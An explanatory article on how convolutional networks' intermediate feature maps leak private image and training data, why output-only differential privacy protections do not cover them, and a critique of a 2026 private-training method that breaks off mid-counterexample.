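# Privacy leakage from the feature maps of convolutional neural networks, and what protecting only the output leaves open

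## What a convolutional network computes, and who can see it

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that applies a fixed series of numerical steps to an image to produce an answer, such as which of ten kinds of object the picture shows. Phones use these networks to sort photographs, and hospitals use them to read scans. Each step turns one array of numbers into another. The arrays between the image and the answer are called feature maps, though many papers call them activations or intermediate representations. The steps also contain numbers called weights, which developers set by training the network. They run many labelled images through it and adjust the weights until the answers mostly match the labels.

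Feature maps keep a good deal of the image, so someone who obtains one can often rebuild the picture, infer a fact about the person in it, or tell whether a given picture was among the training images. Huang, Huang and Meng (2024), in *Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think*, argue that established privacy frameworks concentrate on a model's final outputs or its training data and neglect the hidden layers in between. A service that only rounds off or randomises its answers (output-only protection) can still leak private information through its feature maps. How much it leaks depends on what the feature maps contain and who can obtain them.

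### From 3,072 numbers to ten

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue intensity, so one image is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The example here uses the first four layers of that network and gives the remaining layers ordinary sizes.

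A convolutional layer consists of filters, and each filter in the first layer is a block of 27 weights, three by three for each of the three colours. At one position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the 27 intensities they cover, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose the constant is zero and the filter has −1 down its left column, +1 down its right column and zeros between. On a patch of even colour it gives zero. On a vertical edge, with intensity 50 on the left and 200 on the right, it gives 3 × 150 = 450 for each colour and 1,350 in all. The network repeats this at every position, adding a border of zeros around the image so that the filter can also be centred on the outermost pixels. The result is a 32 × 32 grid, called a channel, that marks where vertical edges lie.

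The first layer has 64 such filters, so its output has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, about 21 times as many as the image. Each is a weighted sum of 27 intensities. Anyone who has the output and knows the weights therefore has 65,536 linear equations in 3,072 unknowns, which strongly suggests that the first layer hides little.

The network then applies ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The array keeps its size but loses the magnitudes of the negative values. After another convolution and another ReLU, a pooling step divides each channel into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. Pooling discards three of every four numbers, as well as the position of the largest one within its block.

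| Stage | Shape (channels × height × width) | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| Two convolutions, 64 filters each, with ReLU | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 after each |
| Pooling | 64 × 16 × 16 | 16,384 |
| Two convolutions, 128 filters each, with ReLU | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 after each |
| Pooling | 128 × 8 × 8 | 8,192 |
| Two convolutions, 128 filters each, with ReLU | 128 × 8 × 8 | 8,192 after each |
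| Pooling | 128 × 4 × 4 | 2,048 |
| Fully connected layer with ReLU | 512 | 512 |
| Fully connected layer (logits) | 10 | 10 |
| Softmax | 10 | 10 |

The array has fewer numbers than the image only after the third pooling. This count is a poor measure of information, since many of the numbers may be redundant or zero, but for most of the network's depth the array is easily large enough to hold the image.

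A feature map also keeps the image's layout. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that in networks of this kind, the feature at one position describes the part of the image at the same relative location. A face in the upper left of the photograph leaves traces in the upper left of every channel. Fully connected layers lose this layout, because each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. Past that point, He and colleagues found inversion much harder. They also observed that systems which divide a network between a device and a server usually run all the fully connected layers on the server, so the device sends features that still have the image's layout.

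The last fully connected layer produces ten logits, one raw score per class. Softmax turns the scores z into probabilities by pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)). If "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3 and the other eight classes score 0, the softmax output is about 84% cat, 11% dog and 0.6% for each of the rest. Because the ten probabilities add up to one, only nine of them can vary freely, compared with 3,072 numbers in the image. A privacy guarantee about the probabilities therefore covers only a very small part of what the network computed.

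### Two different people to protect

An inference input is an image that someone gives to a trained network to classify. A training record is an image used to train the network. Both can leak through feature maps, but by different routes, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from failing to distinguish the two kinds of leak.

Suppose a hospital trains a network on last year's scans and uses it on a scan made this morning. This morning's scan doesn't change the weights, and once the arrays computed from it are gone, the network retains nothing of it. But its feature map is a direct function of the scan, so while the map exists, anyone who holds it can try to invert the function and recover the scan. This attack is called feature inversion. Last year's scans shaped the weights, so they affect every feature map the network computes, even if they are never run through it again. An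 attacker who already has a copy of one of those scans can run it through the network and examine the hidden layers for signs that it was used in training. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such signs arise because training tends to gather its own examples into dense regions of the hidden-layer space, apart from images the network wasn't trained on.

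Inference inputs are harder to reconstruct from deeper layers, but Meng and colleagues found that deeper layers reveal more about who was in the training set. Exposing a deeper layer instead of a shallower one can therefore better protect the patient whose image is being analyzed while increasing the risk to patients whose images were used for training. Private training limits what the weights retain of any training record, but it doesn't protect inference inputs, because the trained network still computes a fixed function of each image it receives.

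Risks to the training data are easily confused with risks to the image being processed. Huang and colleagues present hidden layers as a danger to the training data, but one of the things they measure is how strongly a layer's output responds to changes in the input image, which bears mainly on the privacy of the image being processed. The term "model inversion" adds to the confusion. It first meant recovering facts about training records from a trained model, but He and colleagues use it for rebuilding an inference input from a feature map. They also noted in 2019 that existing defences were all aimed at protecting training data.

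### Where feature maps leave trusted hands

A feature map that stays on the owner's machine is no more exposed than the image stored there. The privacy risk begins when another party receives the feature map.

The most studied case is split inference, which many papers call collaborative inference. The owner cuts the network at a chosen layer, the split point. The device runs the layers before the cut on the image x and sends the resulting feature map v = f₁(x) to the server, which computes the answer y = f₂(v). Networks are split this way because small devices lack the memory and battery to run a whole network, and sending raw images takes bandwidth. More than two parties can share the computation. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with a low battery that passes part of its computation to a neighbour. Every participant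 after the first holds a feature map.

Split learning divides the network in the same way during training. The device sends the feature map of a training image, and the server finishes the computation and returns the corrections for the device's weights. They repeat this exchange many times for every image. Because each image is a training record, the same person faces both risks.

A customer of an embedding service submits an image and gets back its feature map, a list of numbers from a hidden layer, to use for search or in its own classifier. Meng and colleagues group two other arrangements with embedding services: small networks that learn by imitating the hidden layers of a large one, and modular systems in which one fixed network feeds many small task-specific ones. In all of these, the recipient sees the hidden-layer outputs of a network that may have been trained on other people's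 pictures. If the customer stores the lists in a database, anyone who copies it also gets feature maps of the customer's images.

Feature maps can be exposed inside a single machine. Some designs run only a few layers of the network in a secure enclave, a region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The other layers run outside because enclaves are slow for this work, so feature maps pass through ordinary memory. Logs are easy to overlook. Engineers save activations to debug a model or to detect changes in the incoming images, and the saved activations can be kept longer than the images, under looser access rules. He and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Wei and colleagues, who recovered very simple images from the power consumption of a chip running a convolutional network, though the attacker first had to plant malicious hardware or software on the victim's device.

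### Split inference in 2025 and 2026

Split inference is still uncommon. Eimon and colleagues report that most machine-vision systems stream ordinary video to a server, which runs the whole network. But MPEG, the body behind many common video formats, is now developing a standard for sending feature maps instead, called Feature Coding for Machines (FCM). It called for proposals in 2023. Canon, InterDigital, Sharp and China Telecom were among those that answered, according to Eimon, Merlos and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision*. MPEG issued a committee draft at its 154th meeting, held from 27 April to 1 May 2026 according to Timmerer (2026), in *MPEG Column*. FCM advanced to Draft International Standard at the 156th meeting, in Hangzhou, as Multimedia Communication's *MPEG news* (2026) reported on 10 November. The final draft is the next formal stage. This progress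 is well behind an earlier timetable in Streaming Learning Center's trade article *Feature Coding for Machines*, which put the draft standard in October 2025 and a compliant product in July 2026.

A common type of detection network produces four sets of feature maps at its split point, with 256 channels each, and together these can take more bandwidth than the video they came from. An FCM encoder shrinks them with a small neural network and drops the channels whose values hardly vary. It tiles the remaining channels into a single grey frame, rounds the values (usually to 10 bits) and compresses the frame with a conventional video codec. The receiver reverses these steps and feeds the restored feature maps to the rest of the network. In one object-detection test by Eimon and colleagues, FCM used roughly 90% to 95% fewer bits than streaming video for similar accuracy, and accuracy stayed within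 about 1.5 points of the uncompressed network's.

The intended uses include surveillance cameras in shops and public places, cars that share what their cameras detect, and augmented-reality glasses. Most of these uses involve filming people who have not agreed to it, so it matters whether the engineers cite privacy as a reason for the design.

The standards bodies do not present FCM as a privacy measure. MPEG gives two motivations for it: spreading the computation over several machines, and better compression than sending video. The scope that ISO publishes mentions bitrate, task performance and computational complexity. The privacy argument comes from researchers who work on the standard. The group at Florida Atlantic University that answered MPEG's call writes in one of its two overview papers that split inference offers "strong privacy", and in the other that the transmitted features are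 "privacy preserving because they no longer resemble raw images". The argument is older than FCM, and He et al. set out to test it after finding it in earlier work on split networks.

As stated, the argument is weak because it concerns how an array looks to a human eye, and a compressed file does not look like its contents either. Privacy depends on whether someone can reconstruct the image from the array. In November 2026, Perera and colleagues, a team that shares four members with the overview papers, recovered recognisable images from the features of five modern networks. They reported that their method also outperformed rivals on compressed features. They present inversion partly as a service, for instance to let a guard view the scene behind an alert, but an intruder with access to the feature map could use inversion in the same way.

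Standardisation also removes a small obstacle to reading the stream. Any compliant decoder can read what any compliant encoder wrote, so the coding itself keeps nothing secret. Encryption can protect the stream in transit, but the server has to decrypt it, and in most of these systems the server is the party to worry about.

### Differential privacy and post-processing

The strongest privacy promises in machine learning take the form of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a property of a randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and releases something: a statistic, a set of weights, an answer. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible releases,

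Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can change the probability of anything an observer might see by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose the dataset is one person's yes-or-no answer, and M reports it truthfully with probability 3/4 and flips it with probability 1/4. M is then three times as likely to report "yes" if the true answer is yes as if it is no, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105.

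The user of the definition decides what counts as a record. If D is the training set, the formula limits what anyone can learn about one training image but has no term for an image that a customer submits later.

The post-processing rule explains much of differential privacy's appeal. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any computation that uses M's release without accessing the data again, then g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private, however much computing power g uses. For a deterministic g, this holds because g(M(D)) falls in a set T exactly when M(D) falls in the set of releases that g maps into T, and the inequality in the definition already covers every set of releases.

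The rule extends a release's protection only to what someone computes from that release. A classifier computes its feature maps before the softmax output, so adding noise to the output does not protect them.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score a rebuilt image

An attacker trying to reconstruct an inference input has its feature map v. In split inference, the attacker usually also runs the server-side layers f₂. He and colleagues consider settings that differ in what the attacker knows about f₁, the layers on the device, and later work has largely kept these settings.

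In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the structure and weights of those layers. This is common because many owners deploy a published network unchanged. A company that writes the phone app and runs the server would naturally know them too, since it supplied both halves of the network.

A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can send chosen images through f₁ and record the feature maps, for instance because the service is open to the public. Perera et al. use a strict version, in which the attacker collects the pairs of images and feature maps once, in advance, and knows neither the network's architecture nor the layer that produced the features. The images available to the attacker matter a good deal. He et al. tried the original training set, different images of the same kind, and pure random noise.

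A query-free attacker can do neither. It has v, the later layers f₂ and some images resembling the training data, and must build a substitute for f₁ from them. Someone who steals a log file may have even less.

Researchers most often score the result with two measures, both of which compare the rebuilt image with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, is pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For images with intensities from 0 to 255,

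PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding intensities. A typical error of 25.5 steps gives 20 decibels, an error of 2.55 steps gives 40, and each halving of the error adds about 6. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. He and colleagues count a rebuilt image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable, a threshold they chose themselves.

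## Reading a privacy claim: what a guarantee on the output covers

Privacy claims about classifiers seldom mention feature maps. A vendor promises that a model is differentially private, or that it returns nothing but a label, and the buyer has to work out whether that helps with the leak at hand. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in the database. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) wrote the agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which describe common pitfalls, to help organisations judge such promises. For an image classifier, three questions do most of the work:

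1. Whose data does the claim protect: the people in the training set, or the person whose image the network is classifying now?
2. Which released quantity does it cover: one label, a list of scores, a fixed number of answers, or the weights?
3. What else does the adversary see? It might be a feature map, a log file, or ten thousand answers to the same query.

A proof that a model protects its training records does not cover a new patient's scan when the trained model processes it, and a proof about a single output label assumes that the adversary sees only that label. Most problems with output-only protection arise because the proof doesn't match how the model is used, though the mathematics is usually sound.

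### What bare scores reveal

*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) shows that an attacker can reconstruct faces from the full softmax output of an unprotected service. The service's classifier sorted small greyscale photographs among 530 people with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker could query the classifier but did not know its weights or its training photographs. The attacker ran photographs of 9,881 other celebrities through it and trained a second network to reconstruct each face from its 530 scores. The second network then produced recognisable faces from the scores of people it had never seen.

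Anyone with precise softmax scores can recover the logits up to a constant shift. Softmax divides every exp(zᵢ) by the same sum, so the logarithm of pᵢ is zᵢ minus a constant. Yang and colleagues fed these recovered logits to their inversion network because it worked better on them than on the probabilities.

Much of each reconstruction came from the attacker's knowledge of what faces look like. When the researchers trained the inversion network on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles instead of faces, it did poorly. It also produced more generic faces when it had fewer scores. For a photograph in profile, it produced a face looking at the camera when given only the ten or fifty highest scores, and a face in profile only when given a hundred. This evidence is a handful of randomly chosen pictures judged by eye, but it's enough to show that a long score list can't be treated as anonymous. A list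 of ten scores carries much less information, and the reconstructions from small classifiers tended towards a typical member of the class.

The classifier's developer can reconstruct inputs more accurately than an outsider can. Yang and colleagues trained the face classifier and the inversion network together, which cut the average reconstruction error from 0.107 to 0.0085 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.5 points. Training only the inversion network, on the classifier's own training photographs plus the celebrity photographs, worked just as well.

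### Publishing less: rounded scores and bare labels

The obvious remedy is to round the scores, return only the top few, or return only the label. The label alone reveals little about the particular photograph. With only the label from the face network, the attacker could draw a typical picture of the named person, but it would always face forward, whatever the pose in the original.

Training records are another matter. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, and early membership inference attacks read that confidence from the scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that an attacker can do without scores. The crudest attack, which they call the gap attack, guesses "member" whenever the network classifies the image correctly. On an even mix of members and non-members, its accuracy is

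1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

Their stronger attack estimates how far an image lies from the network's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes. It starts from an image with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the target, using only the labels the network returns. Training images tend to lie further from the boundary, so the attack treats a large distance as evidence that the image was in the training set. On a CIFAR-100 network trained with 30,000 images, the boundary attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack using full scores and 83.5% for the gap attack.

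These networks were badly overfitted. By the formula, a gap attack accuracy of 83.5% means that they were 67 points more accurate on training images than on new ones. On a digit classifier trained with 1,000 images, the best label-only attack reached only 58.7%, where random guessing gets 50%. So the results show that hiding the scores does little to protect a badly overfitted network, but not that every classifier leaks this much.

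Query limits help less than they might. The boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the score-based attack, at an estimated cost of around 25 cents per image. *OSLO* (2024) describes a label-only attack that needs just one query.

### Perturbing the scores

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) still releases the model's scores but alters them to hide membership. The defender trains their own membership classifier, then looks for a small change to each score list that brings this classifier close to random guessing. The change must keep the top label the same, and the scores must still form a probability distribution. The service applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. MemGuard formally guarantees the unchanged label and the limit on average distortion, which preserve the usefulness of the scores, but its evidence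 for privacy is experimental.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues reran those experiments on four datasets of non-image records, using attacks that don't use the scores. The figures are attack accuracy in percent. The label-only attack adds random noise to the input and counts how often the label stays the same.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
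|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Purchase | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Texas | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Adult | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard stopped the score attack, as designed, but it could not affect a label-only attack because it never changes a label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect rounding and top-few lists to fail for the same reason. Jia and colleagues missed this weakness in MemGuard because they tuned the attacks on models without it and then ran them on models with it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also propose an easy check that a buyer can ask for. If a score-based attack does worse than the gap attack, the defence is masking the scores without removing the leak.

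### Noisy voting

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) has a privacy proof. The owner splits the training data into disjoint parts and trains a separate "teacher" network on each. For every query, the teachers vote, the service adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts, and the customer receives only the label with the highest noisy count. Each training record can affect only one teacher, and therefore one vote, and the noise is large enough to obscure a single vote. The service tracks the total privacy loss and stops answering when it reaches the privacy budget.

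The proof concerns the teachers' training records and the returned labels. In *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022) examined what happens to the query itself. The ensemble computes vote counts from the input as an intermediate result, and they contain more information than the winning label. Wang and colleagues found that a customer can recover these counts by sending the same query many times.

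For one of the digit images used to test the attack, 117 of the 250 teachers voted for one class and 99 for another. Without noise, the service would return the first class every time, and the customer could not tell that the vote was close. With noise of standard deviation 40, and ignoring the other eight classes, the first class wins about 62% of the time, and the customer can work out the 18-vote margin from that frequency. The attack collects the frequencies for all ten classes and searches for the vote counts that best explain them. Within PATE's usual privacy budgets, it miscounted 11% of the votes on average for handwritten digits and 5% for house numbers. Between noise levels of 40 and 100, more noise generally made the attack more accurate for the same number of queries, because the losing classes then turned up often enough to count.

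Vote counts can reveal private attributes because teachers tend to disagree about people who are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from census records, with the education columns removed, and guessed that anyone on whom fewer than 75% of the models agreed held a PhD. On a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and others, 75% of these guesses were right. The signal is weak, because PhD holders make up about 1% of the data, and at that rate only about 3 in 100 guesses would be right. But an attacker gets it from records that contain no education data, and the privacy accounting doesn't cover it because the person queried about is not in the training data.

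Storing the first answer to each query and repeating it would block the attack, but a customer could get around this by changing the input slightly.

### Private prediction and private training

PATE is one form of private prediction, which trains ordinary networks and randomises their outputs. The alternative is private training, which randomises the training so that the weights themselves are differentially private. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compares the two as ways of answering B queries under one overall ε.

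Under private training, the number of answers B can be infinite, because the weights are already private and computing answers from them causes no further privacy loss (the post-processing property). Private prediction uses up part of ε with each answer. In one of the tested methods, 256 models vote and the service returns label y with probability proportional to exp(β × votes for y), where β = ε/B. Suppose all 256 vote "cat" out of ten classes and ε = 1. With B = 100, β is 0.01, "cat" has weight e^2.56 ≈ 12.9 against 1 for each other class, and the service returns "cat" 59% of the time. With B = 1,000, it returns "cat" about 13% of the time, barely better than picking at random. Allowing a small δ reduces this problem, because the privacy loss then grows with the square root of the number of answers.

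On CIFAR-10, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, van der Maaten and Hannun found that DP-SGD, the standard private training method, beat voting once the service had to answer more than about five queries. DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the weights at each training step and adds noise to the step. Even at ε = 5, the better of the two methods fell at least 30% short of the ordinary network's 86.6% accuracy.

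The choice also affects what feature maps can reveal about the training records. If the weights are private, the guarantee for those records extends to every hidden layer, because a feature map that someone computes from the weights for an image of their own is post-processing. Private prediction uses networks trained without that protection, so their hidden layers may reveal information about the training records. Neither approach protects the image that a customer submits.

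*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers via iDP Verification* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives a perfect guarantee, but only for the labels a classifier returns. The method compares a network with all the networks that the same training would have produced with one record left out. It uses formal verification to compute a confidence level above which all these networks must return the same label. The service returns the label without noise for queries above that level and randomises only the rest. This achieves ε = 0 and lowers accuracy by 1.4% on average, against 12.7% for the private training methods tested. The guarantee is individual differential privacy, which protects the people in one given dataset rather than in any possible dataset, and the four test datasets are small and tabular. The guarantee depends entirely on the labels agreeing. The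 networks still differ in their weights, and generally in their feature maps, so it does not hold against someone who can see a hidden layer.

### What audits of private prediction found

A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage. An audit attacks the system and calculates a lower limit from how well the attack does. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the proof or the code has a mistake. If it is far below the upper limit, the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

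In *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues audited PATE and three related systems: CaPC, in which each party holds its own data; PromptPATE, in which the teachers are prompts to a language model; and Private-kNN, in which the most similar training records vote. They ran each system on two datasets that differed in one record and measured how well the datasets could be told apart from the answers. One answer leaks so little that they needed about 100 million trials per query. They couldn't train that many sets of teachers for PATE and CaPC, so they estimated how teachers vote and simulated the votes.

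Leakage depended most on the attacker's control over the queries. Repeating one well-chosen query leaked far more than sending ordinary ones, and with ordinary queries the measured leakage from PATE was negligible. Leakage was much larger for PromptPATE, where one planted record can control a whole teacher. The published privacy analysis overstated the leakage even against the strongest attacker. These findings are mildly reassuring about the privacy of training records. The audit did not measure leakage about the queries, which its authors leave to Wang and colleagues.

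Audits of text systems suggest something similar. *ContextLeak* (2025) plants distinctive records, called canaries, among the private examples in a language model's prompt and tests whether noisy voting hides them. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies a related guarantee, which limits how far any inference attack can improve on prior knowledge, to text that an ensemble generates word by word. The standard accounting allowed for about six times the leakage that the paper measured. At one setting, an attacker could not tell whether the model had memorised a canary, but the system still printed the canary at nearly the same rate either way. Hiding who was in the data therefore does not ensure that the output keeps the data's contents private.

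An attack's average success rate can also hide a high risk to individual records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports an attack on CIFAR-10 that, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, identified 4% of training images overall but the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. Anyone reading an audit should ask for the attack's success rate on the most exposed record.

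### Why the guarantee does not reach back

All these protections act at the end of the network. Post-processing extends them only to what is computed from the protected output, so they do not cover the feature maps, which are computed earlier.

Information theory gives the same result from the other side. Write X for the image, V for a feature map and Y for the output. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If the network computes Y from V alone, the data-processing inequality holds:

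I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; V).

Later layers can lose information about the image but can't add any, so the output Y leaks at most as much as the feature map. Low leakage from the output doesn't limit how much the feature map leaks. Adding noise to Y reduces the output's leakage but doesn't change the feature map's.

The two sides of this inequality can be equal, for instance if the later layers happen to be one-to-one, so it does not prove that feature maps leak badly. In a deterministic network, V is a fixed function of X, so I(X; V) is the entropy of V, the average number of bits needed to record which feature map occurred. A label among ten classes has at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of entropy. If no two images share a feature map, V has as many bits of entropy as the image itself, and no information has been lost.

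Even if a feature map contains information about the image, an attacker may not be able to extract it. Cryptographers design one-to-one functions that are, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, yet their outputs have the same mutual information with the input as an untouched copy would. The inequality shows that protecting the output cannot limit the information in a feature map, but experiments are needed to determine whether someone can actually rebuild the image from it.

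If an engineer adds noise to the feature map at one layer, post-processing extends the privacy guarantee to later layers only if every route from the image to those layers passes through the noise. Many networks have skip connections, which carry an earlier array around several layers and add or attach it to a later one. If an array without noise bypasses the noisy layer, the later layers use the image again and the guarantee fails for them. The same problem occurs at a split point where the device sends several arrays, as with the detection networks whose four sets of feature maps MPEG's standard is meant to compress. Adding noise to the deepest set does not protect the other three.

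### Randomised response on a ten-class label

Randomised response reports the network's true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9), and otherwise reports one of the nine other labels at random. At ε = 1, the true label has probability e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23 and each other label has probability 1/(e + 9) ≈ 0.085. The ratio of these two probabilities is e, as the definition requires.

Here the protected record is the submitted image. For any two images, the probability of reporting a given label differs by a factor of at most e. An adversary who considers two images equally likely before seeing the reported label can be at most 73% sure of either one afterward. On average, the label carries no more than 0.11 bits of information about the image. This protection is strong, but it makes the reported label wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

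Suppose the service uses split inference and the device sends the server the first layer's feature map. The server receives this array before it computes and randomises the label. For two images with different feature maps, the observed array has probability 1 under one image and 0 under the other, so no finite ε bounds the ratio. The guarantee on the label still holds, but it does not stop the server from inverting the feature map.

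Repeated queries weaken the guarantee even against an adversary who sees only labels. Each fresh answer about the same image adds another ε to the bound on privacy loss. After 100 answers, the true label will have appeared about 23 times and each of the others about 8 or 9 times, so the adversary can pick the most frequent. The program should draw the random label once for each image and reuse it.

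### When output-only protection is enough

Protecting only the output is enough when the adversary sees only the answers. If a phone runs the whole network itself and reports a single randomised label, the guarantee covers the photograph. Output-only protection is also enough for a hospital that runs a classifier on its own machines and lets outsiders query it under a fixed budget, if the concern is the privacy of patients in the training set. The hospital has to keep the weights and feature maps in-house and count the answers across all customers who might pool them. The guarantee does not protect against the hospital's own staff and systems. It also does not cover the images outsiders submit, because the hospital receives them whole.

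A privacy guarantee on the output does not protect feature maps that reach an untrusted party, whether through split inference or a copied log of activations, even if the service's answers disclose very little.

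## Why noise on the softmax output does not make the trained weights private

Adding noise to the softmax output at every training step does not make the trained weights private through post-processing, even though the network corrects its weights using the difference between that output and the correct label. The approach would be attractive if it worked, because private weights would protect the training records at every layer, and the noise would be added to ten numbers instead of millions.

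Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. They report 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, against 56.4% for DP-SGD and 92.35% for their own network without noise. The comparison with DP-SGD isn't like for like, because the DP-SGD figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different network, and DP-SGD also hides the labels, which Rao and colleagues treat as public. More seriously, their privacy proof is wrong, so their claim of ε = 1 is unsupported.

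### The Dirichlet algorithm

The loss measures how wrong the network is about an image. Here it is −log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, from the last layer to the first.

Each training step of the algorithm goes as follows:

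1. Put each training record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Run each image in the batch through the network to get its softmax output s.
3. Replace s with a random list of probabilities p̃, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters r·s + α.
4. Compute the loss −log p̃ᵧ, where y is the image's public label.
5. Average the gradients of these losses over the batch and update the weights, with no clipping and no further noise.

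A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to one, and the average list is proportional to the parameters. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, Rao and colleagues use r = 0.235 and α = 3. If the network is certain that an image shows a cat, the parameter for "cat" is 3.235 and the other nine are 3. The noisy probability of "cat" averages 10.7%, against 9.9% for each other class, but it typically varies by more than five percentage points from draw to draw, so a single noisy list reveals almost nothing about the network's prediction.

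Yet the network learns well. Rao and colleagues prove that, on average, the gradient for each image with respect to the logits is smaller than in ordinary training but points in the same direction. With these settings, it shrinks to about 8% of its usual size when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 90%, and a higher learning rate makes up for that. So the update must contain much more information than the noisy list.

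### What backpropagation uses

Rao and colleagues calculate the privacy loss from releasing the noisy lists at one step, reduce it because each record is rarely in the batch, and add it up over all the steps. To extend the privacy guarantee from the lists to the weights, they argue that "backpropagation only post-processes private data", meaning that it uses the noisy lists and never the batch itself.

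Backpropagation uses the batch itself as well as the noisy probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight depends on how the noisy probabilities change with the logits, which depends on the clean softmax output s, and on how the logits change with the weight, which depends on the feature maps. If a program treated the noisy probabilities as constants, the gradient would be zero and the network would learn nothing.

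The last layer shows the problem most clearly. Let h be the list of features entering it, so that the logits are z = Wh + b, with weights W and constants b (the bias). Let e = ∂L/∂z be the error signal, which has one number per class. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂W = e hᵀ and ∂L/∂b = e.

For each class, the weight gradient is h multiplied by that class's error, and the bias gradient is the error itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives h exactly, provided the error isn't zero.

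Suppose h = (2, 0, 5). If the noise makes the error for some class −0.3, the weight gradient for that class is (−0.6, 0, −1.5) and the bias gradient is −0.3. If the noise makes the error 1.1, the gradients are (2.2, 0, 5.5) and 1.1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 0, 5) both times, because the noise changes only the number that multiplies h, and the bias gradient equals that number.

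This ratio is well known from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network and send in gradients instead of data. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) traces it to papers from 2017 and 2020, and *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states it as a lemma. *ARES* (2026) derives that with several images in the batch, the ratio is a weighted average of their feature lists. If a second image has features (0, 4, 1) and error 1.1 while the first has error −0.3, the summed weight gradient is (−0.6, 4.4, −0.4) and the summed bias gradient is 0.8. The ratio, (−0.75, 5.5, −0.5), matches neither image, but the first image alone could not have produced its nonzero middle number.

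Convolutional layers reuse each filter weight at many positions, so the weight's gradient is a sum over all of them and doesn't give such a simple ratio. The gradient still depends on the layer's clean input. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reconstructs a single training image by starting from the fully connected layer and working back through the convolutional layers.

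### A counterexample with two images

The counterexample below is a new, unpublished derivation from the paper's definitions. No revised version, reply or independent critique of the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so readers should check the steps themselves.

Suppose one training step is run on either of two datasets that differ in one record, as the definition of differential privacy requires. D contains only the image x₁, with features h(x₁) = (2, 0, 5). D′ also contains x₂, with h(x₂) = (0, 4, 1). An observer knows the weights before and after the step, and so knows the update.

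Under D, every class's weight update in the last layer is a multiple of (2, 0, 5), whatever the noise, so its middle number is always zero. Under D′, x₂ enters the batch with probability q. When it does, the middle number of the update for x₂'s own class is not zero. This is because raising the logit of the correct class always raises that class's sampled probability, so its error signal is never exactly zero. The same argument works for any two images where h(x₂) is not a multiple of h(x₁).

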